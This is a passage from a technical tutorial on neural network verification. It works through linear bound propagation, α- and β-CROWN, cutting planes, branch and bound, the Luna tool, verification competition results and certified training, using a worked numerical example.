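and the lower bound on both ReLUs is 0. Substituting the chords into b₂ = 2r₁ + r₂ and writing a₁ and a₂ in terms of the inputs gives

$$b_2\;\le\;0.405x_1+3.738x_2+12.262.$$

The coefficient of x₁ is small because the contributions from 2r₁ (2.33) and r₂ (−1.93) nearly cancel. The bound equals 16 at the centre, and the perturbation can add up to 2 × (0.405 + 3.738) = 8.29, so b₂ is at most 24.29 instead of 32. For b₁, forward mode gives [−36, 28], which is no better than intervals.

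Since b₂ is never negative, its ReLU is always active and s₂ = b₂. The neuron s₁ is unstable, and its chord gives s₁ ≤ 0.4375b₁ + 15.75. The upper bound on y uses s₁ ≥ 0 and the upper bound on b₂, which gives 24.29. For the lower bound, forward mode combines the upper bound on b₁ with the lower bound on b₂, which is zero, and gives −56 again.

**Backward mode.** Start with y and replace one layer at a time:

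$$\begin{aligned}
y&=-2s_1+s_2\\
&\ge -2(0.4375b_1+15.75)+b_2=-0.875b_1+b_2-31.5\\
&=-1.5r_1+2.75r_2-31.5\\
&\ge -1.5\cdot\tfrac{7}{12}(a_1+5)-31.5=-0.875a_1-35.875\\
&=-1.75x_1-0.875x_2-35.875.
\end{aligned}$$

In the fourth line, we replace r₁ with the chord because its coefficient is negative, and r₂ with its lower bound of 0 because its coefficient is positive. The last function equals −36.75 at the centre, and subtracting 2 × (1.75 + 0.875) = 5.25 gives a lower bound of −42. Computing the upper bound takes the same steps as in forward mode and again gives 24.29.

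The improvement from −56 to −42 comes from r₁, which reaches y through b₁ with the coefficient −0.875 × 4 = −3.5 and through b₂ with the coefficient 2. Backward mode adds these coefficients to get −1.5 before it chooses a line. Forward mode sets r₁ as high as possible in b₁ and as low as possible in b₂. Since r₁ can be as high as 7, this lowers its bound by 2 × 7 = 14, the whole difference between the two bounds.

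| Quantity | Intervals | Forward | Backward | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | [−36, 28] | [−36, 28] | [−36, 28] | [−36, 22] |
| b₂ | [0, 32] | [0, 24.29] | [0, 24.29] | [0, 20] |
| y | [−56, 32] | [−56, 24.29] | [−42, 24.29] | [−33, 18.86] |

The output does fall to −33, at (2, 1.5), and reaches its maximum of 18.86 at (6/7, 3). If y were a margin, it would be 6 at the centre and negative at some other points in the ball, so no sound verifier could certify this prediction. The bound of −42 is still too low because it combines r₁ = 7 with r₂ = 0, although r₂ is 6 at the only point where r₁ is 7.

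Backward mode is never looser than forward mode when both use the same lines and the same hidden ranges, because adding coefficients of opposite sign at a neuron before applying the lines cannot loosen the bound. According to Xu and colleagues, linear bounds for ReLU networks are at least as tight as interval bounds if the lower lines have slope 0.

### Where the hidden ranges come from

In the example, backward mode needs the range [−36, 28] for b₁ before it can start, because the chord for s₁ depends on that range. Such ranges for hidden neurons are called intermediate bounds, and computing them can take far more computation than the final pass.

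CROWN uses pure backward mode, the most thorough option. It runs the backward algorithm from each hidden neuron in turn, as if that neuron were the output, and concretises the result. The hybrid alternatives need less computation because they get all the hidden ranges from another method and run backward mode only once, from the real output. Xu and colleagues call them IBP+backward and forward+backward, where IBP is interval bound propagation, the interval method used in the example.

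We compare computation in units of one ordinary evaluation of the network, ignoring constant factors. $D_x$ is the number of perturbed input values, $D_y$ the number of outputs, and $N$ the number of neurons that need bounds.

| Method | Source of hidden ranges | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | intervals | 1 |
| IBP+backward | intervals | $D_y$ |
| Forward | forward mode | $D_x$ |
| Forward+backward | forward mode | $D_x$, if larger than $D_y$ |
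| Pure backward | a backward pass for each neuron | N |

The computation in backward mode depends on the number of outputs, $D_y$, because each neuron has a coefficient for every output. In forward mode, each neuron has a coefficient for every perturbed input instead. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and nine margins, so IBP+backward takes much less computation than forward mode. The aircraft networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so forward mode takes little computation and pure backward mode takes far more. During training, bounding the loss instead of the separate margins can reduce $D_y$ to 1.

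In the worked example, IBP+backward, the hybrid that needs the least computation, also returns [−42, 24.29], with no loss of tightness. Intervals put b₂ in [0, 32] and forward mode puts it in [0, 24.29], but the ReLU is active in both cases, so its relaxation is exact. The ranges for b₁ are identical. In deeper networks, the interval ranges grow from layer to layer, so the final backward pass uses looser linear bounds on the ReLUs.

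Xu and colleagues compared some of the methods on a small, ordinarily trained Transformer that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. It classified 82.0 per cent of the test sentences correctly. When up to six words could change to listed synonyms, forward mode certified 35.0 per cent, forward+backward 38.7 per cent and IBP 0.6 per cent. The comparison somewhat disadvantages IBP, which could not use the six-word limit and had to allow every word to change. On an LSTM, an older recurrent design, the two linear methods certified nothing. A better way of combining relaxations therefore makes certification much more effective for some networks but still fails for others, at least when they have not been trained for certification.

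### Perturbing the weights

Weights are also input nodes of the graph, so a verifier can vary the weights with the data fixed, or vary both. If the data is fixed, the first layer's output is linear in its weights, but every later layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain neuron values, so the verifier must relax these products.

Xu and colleagues used this to study a hypothesis about why trained networks work on new data. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures the errors on the training data. Some researchers suspect that networks generalise better when the loss stays low in a wide region around the final weights θ₀. Linear bounds can prove a limit on how much it rises:

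$$L(\theta_0+\Delta\theta)\;\le\;L(\theta_0)+C\qquad\text{for all }\|\Delta\theta\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

This loss cannot be negative, so a lower bound is unnecessary. Minimising the right-hand side during training pushes the network towards weights around which the loss is provably flat.

They trained networks with layers of 64, 64 and 10 neurons on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Each network has about 55,000 weights, so forward mode would need that many coefficients for every neuron, while backward mode needs only one for each output. They used only 1 or 10 per cent of the training data to make overfitting likely.

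Afterwards they computed an upper bound on how much the loss can rise when each layer's weights move by up to 1 per cent of their norm. On MNIST the bound was between 2.79 and 4.77 for ordinary training and between 0.95 and 1.83 for the flat objective. On FashionMNIST it was between 6.43 and 9.60 for ordinary training and between 1.79 and 2.52 for the flat objective.

Test accuracy also tended to be higher with the flat objective, especially when each training step used a large share of the data. Xu and colleagues regard this as some evidence for the hypothesis, but they could not rule out that another effect of the objective caused the improvement. The flatness figures are upper bounds, and only the networks trained with the flat objective had been trained to make such bounds small, so a high value for an ordinary network may partly reflect a loose bound rather than a steep loss. The experiment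 does establish that the loss around the networks trained with the flat objective is at least as flat as the bounds state.

### Other questions the bounds can answer

Once a program can bound any node of a graph, it can prove statements that have little to do with adversarial examples. For example, Boetius and colleagues bound Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the output changes when the feature is added to each possible set of the other features. With $n$ features there are $2^{n-1}$ such sets, so most software estimates the average from a sample of them.

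Their method groups the sets instead. One group might contain every set that includes feature 3 and excludes feature 5. The weights in this group add up to 1/6. If bound propagation proves that the change lies between 0.2 and 0.5 for every set in the group, then the group contributes between 0.033 and 0.083 to the Shapley value. Adding the contributions of all groups gives a lower and an upper bound, and splitting groups narrows the gap until it closes. For a linear model the bounds are exact before any split. In the worst case the number of groups still grows exponentially with the number of features.

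A second application is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what individual parts of a network compute. Researchers usually inspect one input at a time, but Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether an observation also holds for every nearby input. They examined GPT-2, a language model whose attention heads each assign weights to positions in a text. Earlier work had identified two heads in its first layer that attend to repeated words.

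For two attention heads, they tried to prove on 60 sentences with a repeated name that the position with the most weight stays the same when every embedding coordinate moves by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head and on only one for the other. The heads differed much less without perturbation, where the weaker one showed the expected attention on 36 of the sentences.

The study computes its own certificates by describing sets of values with polynomials instead of linear bounds. Polynomials preserve products that a linear relaxation would have to approximate. In a wider test on GPT-2's first layer, with changes of up to 0.001, this method certified 70.2 per cent of cases, compared with 43.5 per cent for CROWN as implemented in auto_LiRPA. Sampling and attacks found no change in 72.7 per cent of cases, so the polynomial bounds certified nearly every case that could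 be certified. Beyond the first layer, the results are not strict proofs, because the method estimates one error term from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor.

The calculation can also run on private data. Song and colleagues run linear bound propagation under a cryptographic protocol in which one party holds the network and the other holds the input. The owner of the input learns the bound on the margin, and neither party sees the other's data if both follow the protocol. Verification took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the neural network and the connection.

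### Luna, an implementation in C++

auto_LiRPA supplies the bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the two highest-placed tools in the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions. It runs in Python, which makes it awkward to call from verifiers written in other languages. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, present an alternative in C++ that also works on general graphs. It offers intervals, backward mode and α-CROWN, a version of backward mode that optimises the slopes of the lower lines.

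Luna begins with an interval pass over the whole graph. It then tightens the hidden ranges with backward passes, but skips those that could not improve the result. It skips the pass for a layer of weighted sums that takes the input directly, because intervals are exact there. It also skips the pass for a ReLU that intervals already show to be stable, for the same reason that the looser range of b₂ did no harm in the worked example. Finally, Luna appends the property as one more layer of weighted sums and runs a backward pass from it to bound margins directly.

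During each backward pass, Luna counts each node's unprocessed successors, like the published algorithm of Xu and colleagues. A fixed order also gives correct results if every node comes after all its successors, and such an order exists for every graph without loops. LeCates and Wu therefore seem mistaken when they state that a fixed reverse order would not guarantee correctness where branches meet. When a node has several predecessors, Luna passes the accumulated constant term to only one of them, because it would otherwise count the constant again where their paths rejoin.

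LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on the 11 of 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 competition that Luna supports. Both programs ran α-CROWN with 20 optimisation steps and a 300-second limit. On CPUs, Luna's average bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two. Luna finished 1,974 of the 2,004 problems, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. With a GPU, both finished every problem, and Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast.

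Part of that advantage comes from start-up time, which was about 0.5 seconds for Luna and 4.8 for auto_LiRPA. Start-up time accounts for nearly all of the difference on a set of small sentence classifiers, where Luna averaged 0.47 seconds and auto_LiRPA 5.10 on ordinary processors. It can't explain the difference on larger image classifiers, where Luna averaged 45 seconds and auto_LiRPA 137.

Luna does not yet support softmax or products of two uncertain quantities, so it cannot compute bounds for a standard Transformer; auto_LiRPA supports both. Like other leading verifiers, Luna uses floating-point arithmetic, so its bounds are sound only up to rounding errors.

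## Tightening a bound that is too loose

When the lower bound on a margin is negative and an attack on the same input finds no adversarial example, the prediction may still be robust. Proving this requires a tighter bound, which a verifier can get by choosing better lines to bound the activation functions, by adding inequalities that link several neurons, or by splitting the problem into cases.

The worked example can illustrate all of these. Its output y has a true minimum of −33, but backward mode gave only the bound y ≥ −42. Suppose the margin is y + 35. The margin is then at least 2 throughout the perturbation set, so no attack can succeed, yet its computed lower bound is −7. A proof requires a lower bound on y above −35.

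### Choosing the slopes by optimisation

On the way back from the output, backward mode reached the expression −1.5r₁ + 2.75r₂ − 31.5. It replaced r₁ with the chord and r₂ with the lower line αa₂, where α was 0. Leaving α open and keeping the hidden ranges as they were gives

$$y\;\ge\;(-1.75-8.25\alpha)\,x_1+(11\alpha-0.875)\,x_2-35.875 .$$

The minimum of the right-hand side over the perturbation set is the smaller of −42 + 16.5α and −38.5 − 27.5α. The bound is tightest where these two lines cross, at α = 7/88, or about 0.08.

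| Slope α | Area enclosed at the ReLU | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 252 | −42 |
| 7/88 | 243 | −40.69 |
| 18/28 | 180 | −56.18 |
| 1 | 140 | −66 |

CROWN's smaller-area rule sets α = 1, which gives the worst bound in the table. The line's error at a₂ = −10 is 10, and multiplying it by the coefficient 2.75 gives an error of 27.5. The best relaxation of a single neuron therefore does not always give the best bound on the output.

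α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and looks for the values that make the final bound as high as possible:

$$\max_{\alpha\in[0,1]^n}\;\min_{x\in S}\;L(x,\alpha),$$

where n is the number of slopes and L is the linear lower bound that the backward pass produces. LeCates and Wu describe how Luna does this. It first runs ordinary CROWN and records the slope at each unstable ReLU as a starting value. It then repeats the backward pass, computes the gradient of the bound with respect to the slopes, and moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope leaves the interval from 0 to 1, Luna moves it back to the nearer end.

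In the example, the method starts at slope α = 1, where the gradient is −27.5. With a step size of 0.01, the first step lowers α to 0.725 and raises the bound from −66 to −58.44. Two more steps bring the bound to −43.31 at α = 0.175. The next step would take α to −0.1, so the method sets α to 0, which gives a bound of −42. Reaching −40.69 from there requires smaller steps.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the bound is sound at every step. A badly chosen step size wastes computation but cannot make the bound unsound. The user can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

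The hidden ranges also depend on slopes. Raising α from 0 to 7/24 reduces the upper limit of b₁ = 4r₁ − 2r₂ from 28 to 24.5, which lowers the chord for s₁. Repeating the final pass with this chord and a new slope of about 0.07 gives y ≥ −36.75. The same ReLU needs a slope of about 0.29 for the bound on b₁ and 0.07 for the bound on y, so it helps to store a separate slope for each target, as Luna does. When the slopes of several layers multiply each other, the problem is no longer concave, and gradient ascent may stop short of the best bound.

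### Why better slopes are not always enough

The margin bound is now −1.75, and no choice of slopes can improve it. The input (2, 1.5) shows why. There, a₁ = 5.5 and a₂ = 0, so the true value of r₁ is 5.5, but the chord allows anything up to (7/12)(5.5 + 5) = 6.125. If r₁ = 6.125 and r₂ = 0, then b₁ = 24.5 and b₂ = 12.25, so y = −49 + 12.25 = −36.75. Each ReLU's output here lies inside its triangle, the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. Any verifier that relaxes every ReLU as a function of its own input must therefore allow this combination, even if it keeps both lower lines and solves a linear program. Salman and colleagues described this limit in 2019 as a convex relaxation barrier.

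An inequality that involves two neurons can exclude the combination. In the example, a₁ = 2.75x₁ + 0.25a₂. Since x₁ is at most 2 and a₂ is at most r₂,

$$r_1\;\le\;5.5+0.25\,r_2 .$$

This holds for every input in the perturbation set, but r₁ = 6.125 with r₂ = 0 violates it. It also gives b₁ ≤ 22 − r₂ ≤ 22, so the chord for s₁ becomes s₁ ≤ (11/29)(b₁ + 36). Substituting that chord into y and then using the inequality again gives

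$$y\;\ge\;-1.034\,r_1+2.517\,r_2-27.31\;\ge\;-33+2.259\,r_2\;\ge\;-33,$$

which is the true minimum. One extra inequality has closed the gap.

Multi-neuron relaxations consist of inequalities that optimisation researchers call cutting planes, which hold for every actual solution and exclude some of the impossible ones. Useful ones are hard to find because even a modest layer contains a very large number of groups of neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN includes two methods that use cutting planes, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. GCP-CROWN can take its cuts from an integer-programming solver, and BICCOS infers them from the search through cases. For example, if the search proves that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 8 both active, then z₃ + z₈ ≤ 1 holds for all counterexamples, where z is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The verifier can use this inequality in every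 other case.

Another way to link neurons is through products of their values. The statement z = ReLU(s) is equivalent to z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0. Because s is a weighted sum of earlier values, the last condition contains products such as xz. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, introduce new variables ξ, ζ and η for x², z² and xz. They bound η with the same four planes that relax a product, and they also require

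$$\eta^2\le\xi\,\zeta .$$

The true values satisfy this condition with equality. For non-negative ξ and ζ, the condition describes a second-order cone, a convex set that standard solvers can handle.

A semidefinite relaxation imposes one condition on the whole matrix of products, which makes it tight but slow. Maleki and colleagues instead impose a small semidefinite condition on selected pairs of values, favouring neurons that have wide ranges and strongly influence the margin. Given the same ranges and linear constraints, the resulting bound lies between those of the linear program and the full semidefinite relaxation, and may equal either. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method certified more inputs than linear programs did and achieved results comparable to α,β-CROWN's. On a fully connected MNIST network, it was orders of magnitude faster than semidefinite programming.

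### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes relaxation error by splitting the problem at an unstable ReLU, which is linear on either side of zero. The verifier bounds the margin in both cases, and if both bounds are positive it has proved the property for the whole perturbation set. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the usual algorithm:

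1. Put the original problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and compute a lower bound.
3. If the bound is positive, discard the problem as proved.
4. Otherwise choose an unstable ReLU, split on it, and put both subproblems in the queue.
5. Stop with a proof when the queue is empty.

The method is complete because, at worst, it fixes the state of every ReLU. The verifier needs tight bounds early to avoid working through every combination of states.

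**Using the split constraint.** Splitting the example on a₂ gives one half where a₂ ≤ 0. In this half r₂ = 0, so b₁ = 4r₁ and b₂ = 2r₁. Both are nonnegative, so y = −8r₁ + 2r₁ = −6r₁. The chord for r₁ gives y ≥ −3.5a₁ − 17.5, whose minimum over the perturbation set is −42, the same as before the split. But this minimum is at (2, 3), where a₂ = 6, which is outside this half.

Linear bound propagation minimises over the whole box and has no direct way to exclude such a point. β-CROWN solves this with a multiplier. For any β ≥ 0, the term βa₂ is zero or negative wherever a₂ ≤ 0, so adding it to a lower bound keeps the bound valid on this half:

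$$y\;\ge\;-3.5a_1+\beta a_2-17.5=(-7-3\beta)\,x_1+(4\beta-3.5)\,x_2-17.5 .$$

At β = 0.875 the coefficient of x₂ vanishes and the minimum over the box is −36.75.

For a split deeper in the network, β-CROWN adds the term when the backward pass reaches the split neuron. This changes the neuron's coefficient, and the pass continues as usual. Gradient ascent can optimise the multipliers together with the slopes. Any non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound, so this search is also sound at every step.

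If there is only one constraint and it is linear in the input, the best multiplier loses nothing. Let the box have centre $\hat x$ and half-widths $\varepsilon_j$, and let the constraint be g·x + h ≤ 0. As shown by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, the exact minimum of a·x + c under this constraint is

$$\max_{\beta\ge 0}\;\Bigl[(a+\beta g)\cdot\hat x-\sum_j|a_j+\beta g_j|\,\varepsilon_j+c+\beta h\Bigr].$$

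This replaces a linear program in all the input variables with a search over a single number.

On the other half of the split, where a₂ ≥ 0, r₂ equals a₂. The verifier has to recompute the range of b₁, and a multiplier of 17/12 gives [−36, 24.5]. The final pass, with its own multiplier, again gives −36.75. Both halves therefore have a bound of −36.75, which is better than the −40.69 with fixed hidden ranges but no better than α-CROWN's result without a split. The remaining error comes from the chord for r₁, which a split on a₂ doesn't remove.

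Now split on a₁ instead. If a₁ ≤ 0, then r₁ = 0 and b₁ = −2r₂ is never positive, so s₁ = 0 and y = r₂ ≥ 0. If a₁ ≥ 0, then r₁ = a₁. With a slope of 0.5 for r₂, the upper bound on b₁ is 4a₁ − a₂ = 11x₁ ≤ 22, and the final pass gives

$$y\;\ge\;-2.845\,x_1-27.31\;\ge\;-33 .$$

A single split proves the property. A rule that always split the neuron with the widest range would have chosen a₂ (width 28) over a₁ (width 12). Practical selection rules estimate how much a split would improve the final bound.

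A split can lower the bound instead of raising it, because the optimiser may settle on worse slopes after the split than before it. Ren and colleagues recorded α,β-CROWN's search trees for five image classifiers. For four of them, at least 97.4 per cent of the paths from the original problem to a final subproblem had no drop in the bound. For the fifth, the share was 72.3 per cent, although 96.6 per cent of its individual splits did not lower the bound.

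Bounds mostly rise as more ReLUs are fixed, so Ren and colleagues fix several at once and skip the subproblems in between. If the deeper subproblem is proved, they search backwards for the earliest subproblem on that path with a positive bound, since a proof there covers more cases. On 500 problems, this method reduced the average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent.

### Splitting other functions and other sets

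Splitting the input range of a sigmoid, softmax or product doesn't make the function linear, but the narrower range allows tighter linear bounds. For tanh on [−1, 2], the upper line reached 1.69 at x = 2. After a split at 0, tanh is concave on [0, 2], so the tangent at x = 1 is a valid upper bound there and reaches only 1.18 at x = 2. The relaxation never becomes exact, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron several times.

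GenBaB is the component of α,β-CROWN that handles such splits. A benchmark of two small vision Transformers gives some idea of GenBaB's value, because the α,β-CROWN team removed every problem that a plain CROWN-like method could prove or an attack could refute. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the remaining 200 problems within 100 seconds each, while PyRAT proved 83 and NeuralSAT proved 67.

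Splitting the input box into smaller boxes often makes a network with few inputs easier to verify. PyRAT does this for small problems and splits ReLUs on larger ones.

Other perturbation sets need different kinds of split. Suppose an attacker may change any five pixels of a 28 × 28 image to any value. There are about 2.4 trillion choices of five pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) groups these choices by limiting how many changed pixels may lie outside a given set. A positive bound for a group verifies every choice in it, so the verifier divides a group only if its bound is not positive. On fully connected networks, this method verified 87.2 per cent of the candidate problems, in 75 seconds on average, compared with 42.5 per cent for the strongest earlier method.

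### Reusing the bounds of a failed attempt

If a bound is negative, most verifiers discard the linear function behind it and split again. Clip-and-Verify, which became part of α,β-CROWN in 2025, keeps it. In the example, α-CROWN's best result came from the linear bound y ≥ −1.989x₁ − 32.77, so

$$y+35\;\ge\;2.227-1.989\,x_1 .$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever x₁ < 1.12, so the failed attempt already proves the property on 78 per cent of the box. On the remaining strip, where x₁ ≥ 1.12, a₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 2.24 − 1 = 1.24, so the ReLU r₁ is always active. The calculation for a₁ ≥ 0 then gives y ≥ −33, which completes the proof without a split.

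Zhou and colleagues call this operation relaxed clipping. Given a linear constraint, it finds the most extreme value each input can take when the others are set as favourably as possible, and trims the box to those values. It needs no solver and tightens the ranges of all neurons at once. The constraint can also come from a split. In the split on a₂, the constraint a₂ ≤ 0 trims the box to x₁ ≥ −4/3 and x₂ ≤ 1.5. This lowers the maximum of a₁ from 7 to 5.5 and gives the exact bound of −33 on that half. The constraint a₂ ≥ 0 trims nothing, so the bound on the other half stays at −36.75.

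Complete clipping uses the one-multiplier formula to tighten the ranges of selected neurons. Zhou and colleagues report that their solver for this formula is about 880 times as fast as Gurobi, a commercial linear-programming solver, with comparable accuracy. In their tests, clipping removed up to 96 per cent of the subproblems on one benchmark.

Solving fewer subproblems does not always take less time, because each one takes longer. On one of three competition benchmarks, complete clipping raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping reduced it to 1,194. The extra work was worthwhile on harder control problems. For the easiest of three, the time fell from 1,602 to 142 seconds, and for the hardest, only complete clipping finished, after about 29 hours.

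### Results from the verification competitions

The yearly competition gives the broadest comparison of these tools. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. The proposer of a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and the limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours. Faster answers earn no extra points. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 for it and the others score proportionally, so the highest possible total was 1,600.

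The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 3,373 problems, with a highest possible total of 2,400. The table shows selected tools.

| Tool | Score 2025 | Solved 2025 | Score 2026 | Solved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
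| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |

In both years the organisers found that the leading tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, also uses zonotopes and integer programming. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

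The solved counts depend heavily on one benchmark, a set of small sentence classifiers that supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 problems in 2026. The scores avoid this by weighting all benchmarks equally.

SuperSimple is a useful baseline for judging more elaborate methods. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them succeeds. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as the best tool, α,β-CROWN, which found 1,182. But it found only 544 proofs, about a quarter of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

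Other verifiers can still be useful alongside α,β-CROWN. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best verifiers complement each other and that none consistently dominates. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum solved many problems that PeregriNN, a similarly successful tool, did not, and PeregriNN solved many that nnenum did not.

Later results weaken this finding but don't refute it. In 2025, α,β-CROWN had the best or joint best score on all 16 regular benchmarks, once the organisers allowed for small rounding differences in counterexamples. Its 2026 total was 56 points below the maximum, so some other tool must have scored higher on at least one benchmark. Even the tool with the best score on a benchmark may fail on problems that another tool solves. It is therefore worth running a second verifier that uses a different method if an important problem remains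 open.

### Choosing a method

The 2026 results are a rough guide to what can be achieved in a given amount of time. The table compares SuperSimple, which stops at α-CROWN, with the full α,β-CROWN. The time limits are averages per problem, and "open" is the number of problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Time limit | Problems | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Open |
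|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 900 s | 60 | 14 | 59 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 54 | 139 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 101 s | 150 | 120 | 121 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 101 s | 200 | 0 | 127 | 40 |
| Hard cases from certified training | 3,072 or more | 360 s | 60 | 0 | 27 | 22 |

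With only a few seconds per input, a sensible order is to run an attack first and then CROWN, or one of its hybrids that compute hidden ranges faster. If some margins are still negative, the next step is to run α-CROWN on them. This may be enough, as it was for the malware classifiers. Those have up to 1.5 million weights, so the number of weights alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

Treating each rival class separately saves time. Maleki and colleagues apply a sequence of verifiers that require increasing amounts of computation to each class, and move to the next class as soon as one succeeds. If the last verifier fails on a class, they stop, because the input can no longer be certified. On a fully connected MNIST network, this method certified as many inputs as semidefinite programming alone and reduced the average time by up to 86 per cent.

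For networks with up to about ten inputs, the next step is to split the input box. For small ReLU networks with more inputs, branch and bound on the neurons often finishes within a minute. α,β-CROWN also offers an alternative for these networks, an integer program that uses the ranges that α-CROWN computes for the hidden neurons.

Verifying larger image classifiers takes a graphics processor, several minutes per input, and a verifier that uses multipliers, cutting planes and clipping. Even then, the verifier will leave some inputs undecided. When Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six networks trained for certification, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, about 5 per cent timed out. The share ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent across the networks. For one training setting on CIFAR-10, widening the network more than doubled the share of timeouts.

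A network with smooth activations or products needs a verifier that can split on general nonlinearities. Competition scores may overstate what a new user will achieve, because many teams tune their tools to each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers state that it runs without such tuning, so it is a reasonable first choice for someone who does not want to adjust settings.

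## Training a network that can be certified

A better verifier certifies more inputs, but even a complete verifier may prove almost nothing about a network trained without regard to verification. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks that change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its brightness range. The network classified 72.4 per cent of the test images correctly under a strong attack, but a complete verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten. Certified training adjusts the weights to make such proofs feasible.

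### Why ordinary training leaves bounds loose

Ordinary training lowers a loss that depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs, and networks with the same outputs can have very different bounds. In the two-class example, the margin ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) equals 1 for every non-negative x. So does

$$100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-99 .$$

For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1 for the first version and −199 for the second. Both versions have the same loss, so minimising it does not favour the one with the better bound.

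Linear bounds would give the true margin in both versions, but they are looser when there are unstable ReLUs. Ordinary training does not limit the number of unstable ReLUs either. Mao and colleagues estimated this number by sampling inputs near MNIST digits and counting the ReLUs that switched on or off. A network trained with interval bounds had about a third as many as one trained against strong attacks, which had far fewer than one trained normally.

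### An upper bound on the worst-case loss

Let y be the true label, since training should make the prediction correct as well as constant, and write $m_j(x)$ for the margin over class j. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy,

$$\mathrm{CE}(x)=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-m_j(x)}\Bigr).$$

Ideally, training would minimise the highest value of this loss over the perturbation set S of each training input, but finding that value exactly is as hard as verification. An attack supplies a lower bound on it, which adversarial training minimises. For a certificate, we need an upper bound. The cross-entropy falls whenever a margin rises, so replacing each margin by its lower bound $L_j$ can only increase the loss:

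$$\max_{x\in S}\mathrm{CE}(x)\;\le\;\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-L_j}\Bigr).$$

The right-hand side is the certified training objective for one input. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives the conditions for using other losses in the same way. The loss must increase with every rival's score and must not change when the same number is added to all scores.

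With three classes and lower bounds $L_j$ of 2 and −1, the objective is log(1 + e⁻² + e) ≈ 1.35. If training raises the second bound to 1, the objective falls to about 0.41. A value below log 2 ≈ 0.69 certifies the training example, because the terms $e^{-L_j}$ then sum to less than 1, so every $L_j$ must be positive.

The bounds consist of matrix products, absolute values and choices between two numbers, so software can differentiate the objective with respect to the weights as it would an ordinary loss. Each step of gradient descent raises the margins and shrinks the bounds' error.

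### Interval training with a growing ε

IBP training computes the $L_j$ by interval arithmetic. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it took about two to three times as long as ordinary training.

Training is difficult at the start because the intervals widen sharply from layer to layer. A common initialisation draws the weights of a layer with n inputs from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. The absolute weights of a neuron then add up to about 1.13√n, so a layer with 1,000 inputs multiplies the radius of the intervals by about 36. A ReLU roughly halves a wide interval around zero before the next layer multiplies it again. After four such layers, a radius of 8/255 has grown to more than 6,000, and the objective measures little besides the width of the intervals.

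The original IBP method therefore increases ε gradually from zero. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recount in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, this took hundreds of epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The method also mixes the ordinary loss with the certified one,

$$\kappa\,\mathrm{CE}(x_0)+(1-\kappa)\,\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-L_j}\Bigr),$$

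and lowers κ from 1 to 0 as ε grows. In 2021, Shi and others shortened the schedule by rescaling the initial weights so that the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer. They also added a penalty that controls how many neurons are active, and batch normalisation, which rescales the values entering each ReLU.

### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

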